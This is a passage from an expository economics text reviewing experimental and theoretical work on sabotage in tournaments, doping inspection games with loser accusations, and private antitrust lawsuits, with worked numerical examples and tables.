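The students in these experiments competed for small sums. Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, ran a similar test with 630 professional vegetable packers in West Bengal, India, for whom the money mattered more. Workers in groups of three had three minutes to pack tomatoes into a basket. The prize spread was 200, 500 or 800 rupees, but the total paid to each group stayed at 1,400. A day's work in the area paid roughly 400 to 600 rupees. Each worker packed under two different spreads, and half faced the larger one first. They packed three times in all, and one randomly chosen round determined their pay.

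In some sessions, an experienced packer from outside the group judged the baskets. In others, the worker's two groupmates counted the tomatoes and rated the packing. The outside expert also scored those baskets, without the workers' knowledge. The table shows how far below the expert's score the peers' scores were on average, in points and as a share of the expert's score.

| Spreads the workers faced (rupees) | Underscoring at the smaller spread | Underscoring at the larger spread |
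|---|---|---|
| 200 and 500 | 10.4 (14%) | 23.3 (28%) |
| 200 and 800 | 5.9 (8%) | 23.5 (32%) |
| 500 and 800 | 12.5 (18%) | 21.5 (30%) |

In all three comparisons, workers underscored their rivals more when the spread was larger. In the second, quadrupling the spread quadrupled the underscoring, the proportional increase that the simplest sabotage models predict. But a spread of 500 rupees produced 23 points of underscoring among workers who also faced a spread of 200, and only about half as much among those who also faced 800, so the experiment gives no single rate for converting a prize into an amount of misreporting. Workers knew both spreads from the start and may have judged each by comparison with the other.

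Workers again marked down quality ratings more than counts. Across the prize schemes, their reports produced a different ranking from the expert's in about 30% to 40% of groups. Larger prizes also did less to improve performance when peers judged. Raising the prize spread from 200 to 800 rupees increased performance from 73 to 87 points when the expert judged. With peers judging, the expert's hidden scores rose only from 72 to 74, a difference that could be due to chance.

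For a final round, the workers chose between the two prize spreads they had tried. With the expert judging, all but one of 270 workers chose the larger. With peers judging, 43% chose the smaller spread when the options were 200 and 500 rupees, 91% when they were 200 and 800, and 77% when they were 500 and 800. In an extra treatment, the larger spread paid the group 67% more in total, and 60% still turned it down. Workers whose packing had received the most unfair ratings under the larger spread were the most likely to avoid it. Those who had underrated their peers the most were no more likely than others to choose it.

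The comparison between peer and expert judges is the weaker part of the design, because those sessions took place months apart and in different villages. The effect of the spread does not have this problem, since the same workers faced both levels. However, the workers were anonymous strangers with no reputation to protect. Firms that deal with each other for years might be more restrained.

### Laboratory tests of prize spread and sabotage

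Other experiments leave out the reports and let participants pay to damage their rivals' output directly, so researchers can compare their choices with exact predictions. In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch 2009), 336 German students played in groups of four for 30 rounds. One player acted as employer and set the pay, and the other three chose levels of effort, e, and sabotage, s. Effort cost e²/70 and sabotage cost s²/20. Each unit of sabotage reduced the output of both rivals by one, and luck added or subtracted up to 60.

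With that much luck, one more unit of either effort or sabotage raises the chance of winning by 1/120. A player who wants only money therefore increases sabotage until its marginal cost, s/10, equals spread/120, which gives s = spread/12. The same reasoning gives e = 7 × spread/24 for effort. The table compares these predictions with the increases that Harbring and Irlenbusch estimated relative to equal pay.

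| Prize spread | Effort: predicted | Effort: observed | Sabotage: predicted | Sabotage: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | 7.1 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 96 | 28 | 13.4 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 144 | 42 | 17.6 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 192 | 56 | 20.9 | 16 | 8.2 |

Sabotage and effort both rose with the spread, as Lazear's model predicts. Over the whole range, sabotage rose about half as fast as predicted, and effort rose even more slowly. The first small spread had roughly the predicted effect on sabotage, but further increases had much less.

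The model predicts behavior less accurately when everyone receives the same pay. Sabotage then costs money and wins nothing, yet players in the basic version still chose an average of 5.7 units. Some may have been confused, and others may have enjoyed it or been retaliating for earlier rounds. Lazear's remedy, narrowing the prize spread, would not reduce this sabotage. One weakness of the design is that employers chose the spread themselves, so a group's history could have influenced both that choice and the amount of sabotage that followed.

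The basic version used neutral language, so players picked a "number A" and a "number B". When Harbring and Irlenbusch called the second number "sabotage" and described the players as employees, its average fell from 9.5 to 7.1. Letting all four players exchange messages reduced it to 4.4. Employers who could talk to their workers chose equal pay 60% of the time, compared with 29% in the basic version. The benefit of talking disappeared by the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect. Raising everyone's pay made the players work harder but did not reduce sabotage, perhaps because a player can repay a generous employer through extra effort without giving up any chance of winning.

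In earlier experiments, the same researchers found that the number of contestants made almost no difference to sabotage. This is only weak evidence against Konrad's argument that sabotage declines when there are many contestants, because in most of these experiments a single act of sabotage hurts all rivals at once.

In *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) compared people who faced the same opponent throughout with people who faced a new one each time. Those with a constant opponent chose sabotage less often, though not every measure of sabotage fell. This group also performed worse, mainly because its less able participants did poorly.

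### Evidence from sport

The stakes in professional sport are large, and a rule change can alter the prize or the penalty for sabotage for everyone at once. When football leagues began to award three points for a win instead of two, while a draw still earned one, the gain from turning a draw into a win doubled. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta used this change to test Lazear's prediction in Spain, comparing league matches with matches the same teams played in another competition, where the rewards had stayed the same.

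As Harbring and Irlenbusch summarise the study, after wins became worth three points, teams tended to use more forwards and take more shots, but also to use more defenders and collect more yellow cards. Carpenter and colleagues report no net change in scoring. Extra effort and extra sabotage seem to have cancelled out, as they partly do in the models. These measures of sabotage are rough, because fielding another defender is legal and yellow cards depend on the referee as well as the players. Julio del Corral and co-authors found that teams in the lead in the Spanish league became more likely to have a player sent off after the change. A team that is ahead has more to lose from a late equaliser under the three-point rule.

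A 2009 rule change in judo reduced the penalty for sabotage. Referees penalise fighters who break up an opponent's attack by unsporting means. Before the change, even the first minor penalty gave the opponent a small score. Afterwards, the first was only a warning. Loukas Balafoutas, Florian Lindner and Matthias Sutter compared fights before and after the change and found that this kind of sabotage became more common. The prize for winning had not changed, so the result supports the part of Lazear's condition that predicts more sabotage when it is punished less. The parallel for a controller is a rule that lets every competitor make one baseless complaint without penalty.

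Horse races differ in how evenly matched the runners are. In a handicap race, officials make the better horses carry more weight so that the finish is closer. In the tournament model, this increases g(0), the chance that a small change decides the result, and so increases the reward for both effort and sabotage. Alasdair Brown and Subhasish Chowdhury found that handicapping in British races was associated with more interference between runners. This correlation compares different kinds of race, so it is weaker evidence than the effect of a rule change would be. But it suggests that a controller should expect more attacks among closely matched competitors, even if the prize stays the same.

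All of these studies count only acts that a referee saw and punished, so a rise in penalties can mean that players fouled more or that referees became stricter. The data also exclude sabotage that nobody noticed. This gap is minor in judo but very large in business, where a firm that spreads a rumour or withholds information takes care to hide it. Harbring and Irlenbusch ran laboratory experiments for this reason.

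In a 1998 survey of Australian manufacturing by Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey, workers reported less willingness to help within their work groups where promotion incentives were stronger. This fits the theory, but refusing to help is a mild form of sabotage, and the answers could also reflect the firm's culture or how well colleagues got on.

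## Establishing what the accuser knows: the doping model

A student in the envelope experiment could count a rival's envelopes, but athletes who lose a race cannot see what the winner took beforehand. They do know whether they themselves doped. Where doping works well, doped athletes expect to beat clean ones, so those who lose have reason to think that the winner doped too, and that can be enough evidence for an accusation.

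In 2003, Berentsen and colleagues built a model on this inference to find out whether a controller could use it to reduce both doping and testing. They meant it as a design for a reporting system, not a description of how any sport works. The same reasoning applies wherever competitors can see the result but not each other's methods. *On Cheating and Whistleblowing* (Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher, 2004), a revision of the 2003 paper, gives the example of public contracts. If bribery is very effective, a firm that paid a bribe and still lost can be sure the winning bidder also cheated.

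### Testing without accusations

Two equally matched athletes compete for a prize worth 1, and each secretly decides beforehand whether to dope. If both dope or neither does, each wins half the time. If only one dopes, that athlete wins for certain. Without testing, both would dope, and each would have the same chance of winning as if both had stayed clean.

After the contest, the controller sees who won and can test the winner. A test costs k, and catching a doped winner is worth 1 to the controller. A winner who tests positive loses the prize and suffers a penalty, P, such as a ban. The loser gets nothing either way. This is an inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to pay for a check.

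No fixed pair of choices is stable. If athletes never doped, the controller would stop paying for tests, and athletes would then start doping. If athletes always doped, the controller would test every winner, and athletes would then stop. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

The controller is indifferent when the probability that the winner is doped equals k. A doped athlete always beats a clean one, so the winner is clean only if both athletes are. If each dopes with probability α, the winner is therefore doped with probability 1 − (1 − α)². Setting this equal to k gives

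α = 1 − √(1 − k)

With k = 0.36, each athlete dopes 20% of the time.

The testing rate must leave athletes indifferent between doping and staying clean. A clean athlete wins only against a clean opponent, and then only half the time. Since the opponent is clean with probability 0.8, the clean athlete's chance of winning is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. A doped athlete always beats a clean opponent and beats a doped one half the time, so the chance of winning is 0.90. If the controller tests a share t of winners, a doped athlete's average payoff is 0.90 × [1 − t(1 + P)]. With P = 9, this equals the clean athlete's 0.40 when t is about 5.6%. Every contest has one winner, so the controller tests in about 5.6% of contests.

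### Why a harsher penalty leaves doping unchanged

The penalty does not appear in the formula for α. Suppose the controller raises P from 9 to 19 and at first keeps testing at the same rate. Athletes dope less, so fewer winners are doped and a test is no longer worth its cost. The controller then cuts testing until doping is attractive again. By that point, the testing rate has halved to 2.8% and doping has returned to 20%.

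*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out the same result for a single offender. The crime rate equals the inspector's cost divided by the inspector's reward, and the inspection rate equals the offender's gain divided by the penalty. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, describes the general rule that each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, points out that this rule could explain why many field studies have not found less crime where punishment is harsher.

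People do not seem to follow the theory fully. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) conclude from laboratory work that harsher punishment does deter, because people have a limited ability to anticipate each other. The equilibrium is best read as a warning that controllers may relax when penalties rise.

The result also requires that the controller gains nothing from the penalty. Berentsen and colleagues note that if the controller kept the fines, larger fines would reduce doping because the controller would have more reason to test. Doping in the inspection game depends on the cost of a test relative to what the controller gains from catching someone. Halving k to 0.18 cuts doping from 20% to about 9%. In a later model of two athletes and an inspector, *Cheating in a contest with strategic inspection*, Elaad and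 Jelnov (2018) likewise find that cheaper inspection reduces cheating, and that it reduces testing too.

A controller that could commit to a fixed rate of testing would do far better than one that decides whether to test after each contest. In the example, a rate just above 5% would keep both athletes clean if each expected the other to be clean. Doping would turn an even chance of winning into a certainty, a gain of 0.5, but a 5% risk of losing the prize and a further 9 would cancel that gain. A rate above 10% would make doping unprofitable whatever the athletes expected of each other. Berentsen and colleagues doubt that a controller can keep such a commitment, because once doping had disappeared it would have to go on paying for tests that everyone knew would come back clean. Their doubt seems fair for a sports body with a tight budget, but an agency with a legal duty to carry out random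 inspections might keep the commitment, and would then need accusers much less.

If one athlete is the favourite, the controller tests the underdog more often after a win, because doping is a more likely explanation for an underdog's win. Suppose the favourite wins 70% of contests when both are clean or both are doped. In equilibrium the favourite dopes about 26% of the time and the underdog 13%, but the controller tests 7.3% of winning underdogs and 3.7% of winning favourites. The favourite still wins exactly 70% of contests, the same share as if neither athlete could dope.

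### Asking the loser

Berentsen and colleagues then add a step in which the controller asks the loser about the winner before deciding whether to test. The loser either accuses the winner of doping or answers "I don't know". An accuser receives a reward, B, if the test is positive and pays a fine, F, if it is negative. A loser who answers "I don't know" neither receives nor pays anything. B and F are the same terms as in the accusation formula, and the other two terms, c and D, are zero here.

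Doped losers know that the winner was doped, because a clean opponent could not have beaten them. For them q is 1. Clean losers could have lost to a clean or a doped opponent, so they can only estimate how likely doping is. With suitable payments, there is a separating equilibrium in which doped losers accuse, clean losers do not, and the controller tests the winner only after an accusation. In this equilibrium, every accusation is true and every accuser has also doped.

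The new rate of doping follows from comparing two payoffs. Clean athletes still earn (1 − α)/2. Doped athletes win against a clean opponent, who does not accuse them. Against a doped opponent they win half the time, and the loser then accuses them and they suffer P. The other half of the time they lose, accuse the winner and collect B. They are indifferent when

(1 − α)/2 = (1 − α) − αP/2 + αB/2

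which gives

α = 1/(1 + P − B)

The penalty now affects how much athletes dope. The controller no longer randomises, so its costs drop out of the formula, and each athlete's doping has to keep the other indifferent between doping and staying clean. Only a doped loser ever accuses, so a doped athlete is at risk only if the rival has doped too. With a harsher penalty, less doping by the rival is enough to make that risk too great.

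With P = 9, B = 0.1 and F = 0.4, each athlete dopes about 10.1% of the time. Contests then divide as follows.

| Who is doped | Share of contests | What the loser does | Is the winner tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither athlete | 80.8% | says "I don't know" | no |
| Only the winner | 18.2% | says "I don't know" | no |
| Both athletes | 1.0% | accuses | yes |

The controller tests in 1.0% of contests, compared with 5.6% before. The loser is clean in 99.0% of all contests, and in 18.2% of all contests the loser is clean and the winner is doped. A clean loser therefore believes there is about an 18% chance that the winner doped. The accusation threshold is F/(B + F) = 0.4/0.5 = 80%. A clean loser's belief is far below this threshold, while a doped loser's is above it.

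In this model, an accusation settles whether the winner is doped, but an "I don't know" only lowers the probability from 19.2% to 18.3%. About 19 out of 20 doped winners escape. The deterrent works because the penalty is nine times the prize, so even a small chance of meeting a doped rival and winning carries a large expected penalty. Random testing in the earlier game caught about the same proportion of doped winners, but 64% of its tests were on clean winners.

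Everyone is slightly better off than under random testing. Each athlete's average payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.45, and the controller's from zero to about 0.005.

### Conditions on the reward, the fine and the penalty

The payments must give both the athletes and the controller the right incentives. When the athletes differ in ability, σ is the favourite's chance of winning if both athletes are clean or both are doped.

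- **B must be above 0**, so that doped losers gain by accusing.
- **B must be below 1 − k**, which is 0.64 in the example. Otherwise a confirmed accusation costs the controller more than it is worth.
- **F must be above k**, or 0.36, so that the fine covers the cost of the test when the accusation is false.
- **F must be above B/[(1 − σ)P − σB]**, so that clean losers do not gamble on an accusation. For equal athletes this is only about 0.022. The main text of the 2003 working paper has a plus sign in the denominator, but the proof in its appendix gives the minus sign.
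- **P must be above [σ/(1 − σ)] × [B + (1 − k)/(σk)]**, or about 3.66 in the example, so that the controller does not test when nobody accuses.

In practice the fourth condition never decides anything. As Berentsen and colleagues show in the revision, it holds automatically whenever the others do.

The second and third conditions together ensure that the controller gains from testing after any accusation, true or false. This rules out the pooling equilibria that made accusations useless in earlier examples. Doped losers always accuse, because they know that a test will follow and what it will show. Clean losers do not accuse, because if they did, the controller would test every winner, nobody would dope, and all the accusers would pay the fine. The drawback is that the controller profits from false accusations, collecting a fine of 0.4 for a test that costs 0.36, so a real agency in that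 position might come to welcome them.

The last condition fails if the penalty is too mild. At P = 3, athletes would dope so often that the winner would be doped 41% of the time even when the loser said "I don't know". The controller would then want to test those winners too, and the system would break down.

A penalty can also be high enough to sustain the system but too low to reduce doping. In the example, accusations reduce doping only if P is above 4.1.

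| Penalty | Doping, random testing | Tests, random testing | Doping, with accusations | Tests, with accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 11.1% | 20.4% | 4.2% |
| 9 | 20% | 5.6% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| 19 | 20% | 2.8% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

With a penalty of P = 4, the controller saves more than half of its tests, but athletes dope slightly more than before. Penalties must be harsher when the athletes are unequal, because the favourite has less to fear. If the favourite wins 70% of the time, accusations reduce the favourite's doping only when P exceeds about 6.8. At P = 9, the favourite's doping falls only from 26% to 21%, while the underdog's falls from 13% to under 5%.

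### If doping does not always work

The results so far depend on doped athletes never losing to clean ones. In real sport they sometimes do, and then a doped loser may accuse an innocent winner in good faith. The 2003 paper acknowledges this possibility, and the 2004 revision analyzes it for equal athletes.

The example fails if the assumption is weakened even slightly, so that doped athletes beat clean ones 90% of the time. If the payments stayed at B = 0.1 and F = 0.4, with P = 9, doping would be so rare that most doped losers would have lost to clean athletes. They would put the probability that the winner doped at only about 28%, far below the 80% threshold, so they would not accuse and the system would collapse.

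Berentsen and colleagues prove that some combination of reward, fine and penalty always restores an equilibrium in which only doped losers accuse. They lower the fine until the loser's threshold for accusing equals k, the level of certainty at which a test is worth its cost. With a reward of 0.1, the fine becomes about 0.056, and losers accuse if they are at least 36% sure.

But the penalty P now has an upper limit as well as a lower one, because harsher penalties make doping rarer, and the rarer it is, the less a doped athlete can infer from losing. With these payments, P must be between about 2.4 and 6.9. At P = 6, athletes dope 11.5% of the time and the controller tests in 3.3% of contests. With random testing at the same penalty, the doping rate would be 22% and the testing rate 7.0%, so accusations still help considerably, although only 39% of them are true.

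No other choice of reward and fine removes the limit. Rewards and fines only transfer money between the accuser and the controller, so both can gain from a test only if the probability that the winner is doped is at least k. For a doped loser to be that sure, athletes have to dope at least 10% of the time when doping works in 90% of contests, and at least 1.1% of the time when it works in 99%. Berentsen and colleagues' claim that very large penalties eliminate doping therefore holds only if doping is perfectly effective, since otherwise accusers can be sure enough only if some athletes still dope.

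They suggest that with three or more athletes, the controller could wait for two losers to accuse the winner before testing. This would help, but less than it seems to, because two doped athletes who lose to an exceptionally good clean one will both wrongly conclude from the same result that the winner doped.

The papers also differ in what they claim about other equilibria. For perfectly effective doping, the 2003 and 2004 versions prove that there is a unique equilibrium, in which only doped losers accuse. When doping sometimes fails, the revision proves only that such an equilibrium exists, and the 2003 paper had noted that there might be others. The abstract of the published article, *On cheating, doping and whistleblowing* (Berentsen, Bruegger and Loertscher, 2008), no longer includes the sentence about a unique equilibrium in which only a cheating loser accuses. It still claims that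 accusations reduce cheating and testing, and that everyone gains if penalties are large enough.

### If the test makes mistakes

Doped losers who are certain of the winner's guilt can still lose their case, so for them q is the chance of a positive test. With B = 0.1 and F = 0.4, they accuse only if the test detects more than 80% of doped winners, even though all their accusations would be correct.

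Tests could easily fall short of that when Berentsen wrote his first paper on the subject, *The Economics of Doping* (2002). Laboratories could not tell synthetic EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells, from the EPO the body makes. The International Cycling Union instead measured the share of red cells in riders' blood, and barred male riders above 50% from racing for at least fifteen days on health grounds. An accuser in such a sport might be certain that a rival had doped and still have little chance of a test confirming it.

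The 2004 revision shows that the equilibrium still holds when the test makes moderate errors. If the test misses one doped winner in ten and wrongly flags one clean winner in a hundred, doping in the example rises from 10.1% to 11.2%. Random testing with the same test would leave it at about 22%. False positives are a serious problem for random testing but hardly arise here, because as long as doping is fully effective, losers accuse only doped winners and the controller never tests a clean one.

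The revision treats unreliable tests and imperfect doping separately, but their effects would compound. If doped losers are only 39% sure that the winner is guilty and the test misses some of the guilty, their chance of making a successful accusation is even lower. Tests might also wrongly convict clean winners.

### If the controller punishes the accuser

In the equilibrium, only doped losers make accusations, so an accusation reveals that the accuser doped. The controller nevertheless pays the accuser. Berentsen and colleagues point out that this goes further than leniency, the reduced legal punishment for some violators who report, because the accuser makes a net gain.

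They do not examine what happens if accusers doubt this promise. If the penalty for the accuser's own doping is also worth 9, even a 1.1% chance of suffering it cancels a reward of 0.1. The controller can raise the reward to at most 0.64, which would compensate for a risk of only about 7%. Even a sincere controller may be unable to remove the risk, because another agency, a sponsor or a court could act on what the accusation reveals. In the accusation formula, this risk is part of c.

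Exempting losers from punishment need not weaken deterrence much. Berentsen compared the Olympic rules of the time, which gave everyone who tested positive the same punishment, with penalties that depend on rank. For some parameter values in his model, the controller could prevent doping with fewer tests by removing the loser's penalty and leaving the winner's unchanged. Athletes dope to win, so a penalty on winners removes much of the reason to do it. Tests also produce false positives, so a penalty on losers falls partly on weaker athletes who stayed clean.

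### If the accuser inherits the prize

When a sport disqualifies the winner, the runner-up often moves up to first place. Berentsen and colleagues assume this does not happen, so their accuser gains only the reward and nothing from the rival's disqualification. This is the model's most important omission, because the prize can be a large part of a runner-up's reason to accuse.

Suppose a successful accuser receives the prize of 1 as well as the reward of 0.1. The threshold drops from 80% to 27%. Doping rises slightly, since doped losers can now collect more, and a clean loser's belief that the winner doped rises to about 20%. Clean losers still stay silent at P = 9, but by a small margin. If the penalty were below about 6.6, compared with 3.66 in the original example, they would begin to accuse with no evidence except their own defeat.

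It would also be strange to give the prize to an athlete whose accusation has shown that he doped. If the controller passed it on only to clean runners-up, the threshold would be 27% for clean losers and 80% for doped ones, so the prize would encourage accusations from clean athletes, who know less.

The chance of inheriting a disqualified rival's win also affects the decision to dope. In Berentsen's earlier model, which has testing but no accusations, a very weak athlete has no chance of beating a favourite in an unregulated contest and so no reason to dope. Once the sport disqualifies athletes who test positive, the underdog may win because the favourite is out, which gives the underdog a reason to dope. Where both athletes randomise, raising the penalty makes the favourite dope less and the underdog dope more.

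### If the rivals meet again

The model ends after one contest, so the accused cannot retaliate. Berentsen and colleagues mention tournaments with several rounds as further work. They discuss whether competitors might withhold what they know, as in a model by Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra in which a police union always testifies that an accused officer behaved lawfully. They answer that a doped loser gains by speaking once the contest is over. They add that both athletes are better off with the accusation stage than without it, so neither would want to disable it beforehand.

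The first argument depends on there being only one contest. An athlete who gains 0.1 by accusing a rival today may lose much more if that rival can accuse in return next season. The second argument compares accusations only with random testing, but rivals who expect to meet repeatedly could also agree never to accuse each other.

### If the controller would rather not know

All these results also assume that the controller benefits from catching a doped winner. Doing so may seriously harm an organiser that depends on ticket sales and sponsorship. *Nobody's Innocent* (Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp, 2016) adds customers to an inspection game with one athlete and one organiser. The customers withdraw their support after a scandal but cannot tell undetected doping from clean sport.

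In the numerical example, if customers stay whatever happens, the organiser is willing to test and the athlete dopes a quarter of the time. If customers punish doping by leaving after a scandal, the organiser loses them only when doping is discovered, so it does not test and the athlete always dopes.

Buechel and colleagues do not include accusations, but their model implies that a doped loser who expects the organiser to ignore an accusation can expect no reward for making one, however certain the winner's guilt. Buechel and colleagues find that a clean equilibrium becomes possible if customers can see whether the organiser carried out serious tests, even when the results were negative, although an equilibrium with doping also remains possible. The equivalent for a reporting channel would be to publish how many accusations the controller received and how many it investigated.

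## Recognising accusations made for advantage

In the doping model, a loser who accuses a clean winner gains nothing and is fined. But many competitors can profit from accusing an innocent rival if the controller is likely to make a mistake, or if the accusation harms the rival whatever the controller decides.

### Lawsuits between rivals

McAfee and colleagues study the effect of mistakes in a game between two competing firms, a government agency and a court. It has six steps:

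1. Chance gives firm 1 an opportunity either to become more efficient, which is legal, or to restrict competition, which is not.
2. Firm 1 decides whether to take the opportunity.
3. If it does, firm 2 learns exactly what kind of action it was. The government receives only a signal, which is right more often than wrong.
4. Firm 2 complains to the government at no cost. If the signal points to an illegal action, the government decides whether to sue.
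5. If the government does not sue, firm 2 can sue on its own.
6. The court rules, and is also right more often than wrong.

Firm 1 can take customers from firm 2 legally, for example with a cheaper production process, or illegally, for example with an illegal exclusive contract. Both kinds of action move the same amount of profit, T, from firm 2 to firm 1. If the court rules against firm 1, firm 1 must pay firm 2 T in damages and undo the action. Firm 2 always wants that ruling, but the public benefits from it only if the action was illegal.

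Firm 2 knows the truth, so its only uncertainty is about the court. Let e be the probability that the court decides a case wrongly, and L firm 2's legal costs. Firm 2 sues over an illegal action if (1 − e)T is greater than L, and over a legal one if eT is greater than L. It therefore sues an innocent firm whenever

e > L/T

If a successful suit pays T = 30 and suing costs L = 10, firm 2 gains on average from suing an innocent firm 1 when the court errs more than 33% of the time. At an error rate of 30%, the suit brings in 9 on average, which is less than it costs. At 35%, it brings in 10.5, so firm 2 sues whether or not firm 1 has done anything wrong.

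The table shows how this affects welfare, meaning society's gains minus its losses and legal costs. In this example, the two kinds of opportunity are equally common, a legal action adds 40 to welfare, and an illegal one removes 40. The government's signal is right 90% of the time, and each lawsuit it brings costs it 5. The highest possible average welfare is 20.

| Court's error rate | Firm 1's legal costs | Firm 2 sues over | Firm 1 goes ahead with | Welfare if only the government can sue | Welfare if rivals can sue too |
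|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | illegal actions | legal actions | 17.1 | 20 |
| 35% | 15 | all actions | legal actions | 16.6 | 0.5 |
| 35% | 25 | all actions | nothing | 16.2 | 0 |

In the first row, the threat of a lawsuit stops every illegal action and no legal ones, so nobody goes to court. In the second row, firm 2 also challenges every legal improvement. The court cancels 35% of them, which reduces their average value from 40 to 26, and the two firms spend 25 on the case. In the third row, defending a lawsuit costs so much that firm 1 gives up its legal improvements too.

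Every lawsuit in the second row is against an innocent firm, because the threat of being sued deters the firms that would otherwise break the law. The court's caseload alone therefore makes rivals' lawsuits look purely harmful, because it leaves out the violations they prevent.

McAfee and colleagues conclude that letting rivals sue always raises welfare if the court is accurate enough. If it is less accurate, private suits help only when the government is a poor enforcer. In the second row, the cost of a government lawsuit would have to rise from 5 to about 21 before private suits raised welfare. The government also stops suing once rivals are willing to sue, which fits the American figures, where the large majority of suits are private. Relying on rivals alone is never better than letting both rivals and the government sue, since nobody would enforce the law when rivals found it too expensive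 to sue.

The model covers violations that hurt competitors, such as predatory pricing, but not price-fixing, where firms outside the cartel may benefit from the higher prices and have little reason to sue.

### Separating the award from the penalty

American law awards a successful antitrust plaintiff three times its damages. In the example, firm 2 would then receive 90 instead of 30, and an error rate of just over 11% would be enough to make it sue innocent firms. Trebling the damages deters violations more strongly, but it also requires the court to be much more accurate.

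McAfee and colleagues propose that the defendant pay the full amount, with part going to the accuser and the rest to the public. If the defendant pays 90, legal costs are 10 and the error rate is 35%, the accuser should receive between about 15 and 29. At 20, a justified suit brings in 13 on average, which covers the legal costs, while an unjustified one brings in only 7. Firm 2 then sues only over illegal actions, and firm 1 takes only legal ones.

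Alternatively, the rival could pay a fee for the government to sue. At single damages and the same error rate, a fee between 10.5 and 19.5 is worth paying only if the action was illegal, so the government can infer illegality from the payment, which it cannot do from a free complaint. The government needs to know only T and the error rate to set the fee, whereas decoupling also requires it to know both firms' legal costs. But the fee works only if rivals cannot sue on their own and the government cannot sue unless someone pays. Otherwise each side has a reason to wait for the other to act.

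Neither remedy affects D, the gain that does not depend on the verdict. *Transparency and Antitrust Policy* (McAfee, 2009) lists several such gains, including distracting a rival, slowing a deal that would make it more competitive and tying it up in years of litigation. The target of a hostile takeover can also sue the bidder and use the delay to prepare its defences. If a delay is worth more than 10 to firm 2, it covers the legal costs by itself, and firm 2 will sue an innocent rival even in a court that never makes mistakes. An accurate court therefore prevents strategic lawsuits only when D is small.

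### How a few more mistakes change the basic calculation

Firm 2 knows exactly what its rival did. The competitor in the basic calculation has only a warning sign to go on, but has a similar tipping point. Its threshold q* was 0.33, and without the sign it put the probability of guilt at about 2.3%. If the controller errs at the rate e for guilty and innocent competitors alike, the chance that an accusation succeeds is

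q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

For a rival that has seen no sign, this is 31% when e is 30%, so the rival holds back. When e is 35%, this rises to 36%, so the rival accuses. The table shows the effect on 1,000 cases, of which 100 are guilty.

| Controller's error rate | Accusations | Guilty competitors condemned | Innocent competitors condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 125 | 56 | 14 |
| 35% | 1,000 | 65 | 315 |

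Wrongful findings rise from about a fifth of the total to more than four-fifths. Very little of this increase comes directly from the controller's lower accuracy. If the rival had still accused only when it saw the sign, the controller would have condemned about 16 innocent competitors instead of 14. The other 300 or so are condemned because the rival now accuses without having seen the sign.

The tipping point is lower for an accuser with more to gain from the accusation itself. If D is 6 instead of 3, q* falls to 0.17 and the rival starts accusing without evidence at an error rate of about 15%. A controller therefore cannot tell whether its investigations are accurate enough unless it knows roughly what accusers gain from accusing.

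### Settlements and weak claims

McAfee and colleagues leave out settlement, which is how most lawsuits end. Bourjade, Rey and Seabright (2009) include it in *Private Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of Pre-Trial Bargaining*. In their model, an accuser with imperfect evidence files a case and then offers to drop it for a stated sum. If the accused refuses to pay, the case goes to trial.

Suppose damages are 90 and trial costs are 10, the loser pays both, and the court is right 80% of the time. A guilty defendant expects to lose 80 at trial, so it will pay up to 80 to avoid one. An innocent defendant will pay up to 20. The accuser can demand 80, which only the guilty will pay, or 20, which everyone will pay.

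The better demand depends on the accuser's evidence. A rival that has seen the warning sign is 64% sure the defendant is guilty and expects about 55 from the high demand. A rival that has not seen it expects only about 12 from the high demand, so it asks for 20 and gets it. These low settlements do not deter wrongdoing, because guilty and innocent firms pay the same.

High demands create a different difficulty, which Bourjade and colleagues call the "innocent's curse". If the guilty settle, only innocent defendants go to trial. A court that took this into account would acquit everyone, and guilty defendants would then refuse to settle. Bourjade and colleagues conclude that the court should decide on the trial evidence alone and not infer innocence from the failure to settle, even though that inference is correct.

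To screen out weak claims, Bourjade and colleagues recommend making it fairly expensive to file a case but cheap to take one to trial. In the example, any filing cost between 20 and 55 deters the rival that saw no sign but still leaves the better-informed rival with a profit. A lower filing cost would attract both weak and strong claims. High trial costs encourage accusers to settle for small sums. They also suggest that losing accusers compensate the defendant. A payment of 25 would reduce an innocent defendant's average loss at trial from 20 to zero. If accusers' information is poor, the authorities would do as well by opening investigations at random.

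Bourjade and colleagues deliberately ignore the wish to weaken a competitor, but this motive affects how well a filing fee works. A rival with no evidence but a D of 40 expects to gain 60 from filing, while a well-informed rival with no such motive expects to gain 55. Any fee high enough to deter the first also deters the second, because a fee deters the accusers with the least to gain, who are not always those who know the least.

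### When there are several accusers

Controllers often look for a second accuser before they act. Pei and Strulovici show that doing so can make accusations less reliable, although their argument starts with a case where a single accuser is very reliable.

In their model, each witness sees only whether the offender has wronged them personally, and weighs any grudge against the risk of retaliation if the accusation fails. With one witness, a severe punishment makes accusations more informative. Even a small chance of such a punishment deters offenders, so in equilibrium the judge seldom convicts. Accusing is therefore risky, and only strongly motivated witnesses do it. Being wronged adds a fixed amount to a witness's motivation. If grudges follow a bell curve, this makes a bigger relative difference to how many people accuse when only those at the extreme end are willing to do so.

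For example, suppose grudges follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that punishing a real offence and avoiding retaliation are each worth 1 to the witness. If half of accusations lead to conviction, witnesses accuse 50% of the guilty and 16% of the innocent, a likelihood ratio of about 3. If only one accusation in five leads to conviction, they accuse fewer than 0.2% of either group, but the likelihood ratio rises to about 43. Without any retaliation, they accuse 84% of the guilty and 50% of the innocent, and the ratio is only 1.7. Some risk to the accuser therefore makes accusations more credible but rarer. This result may not hold if extreme grudges are more common than the bell curve implies.

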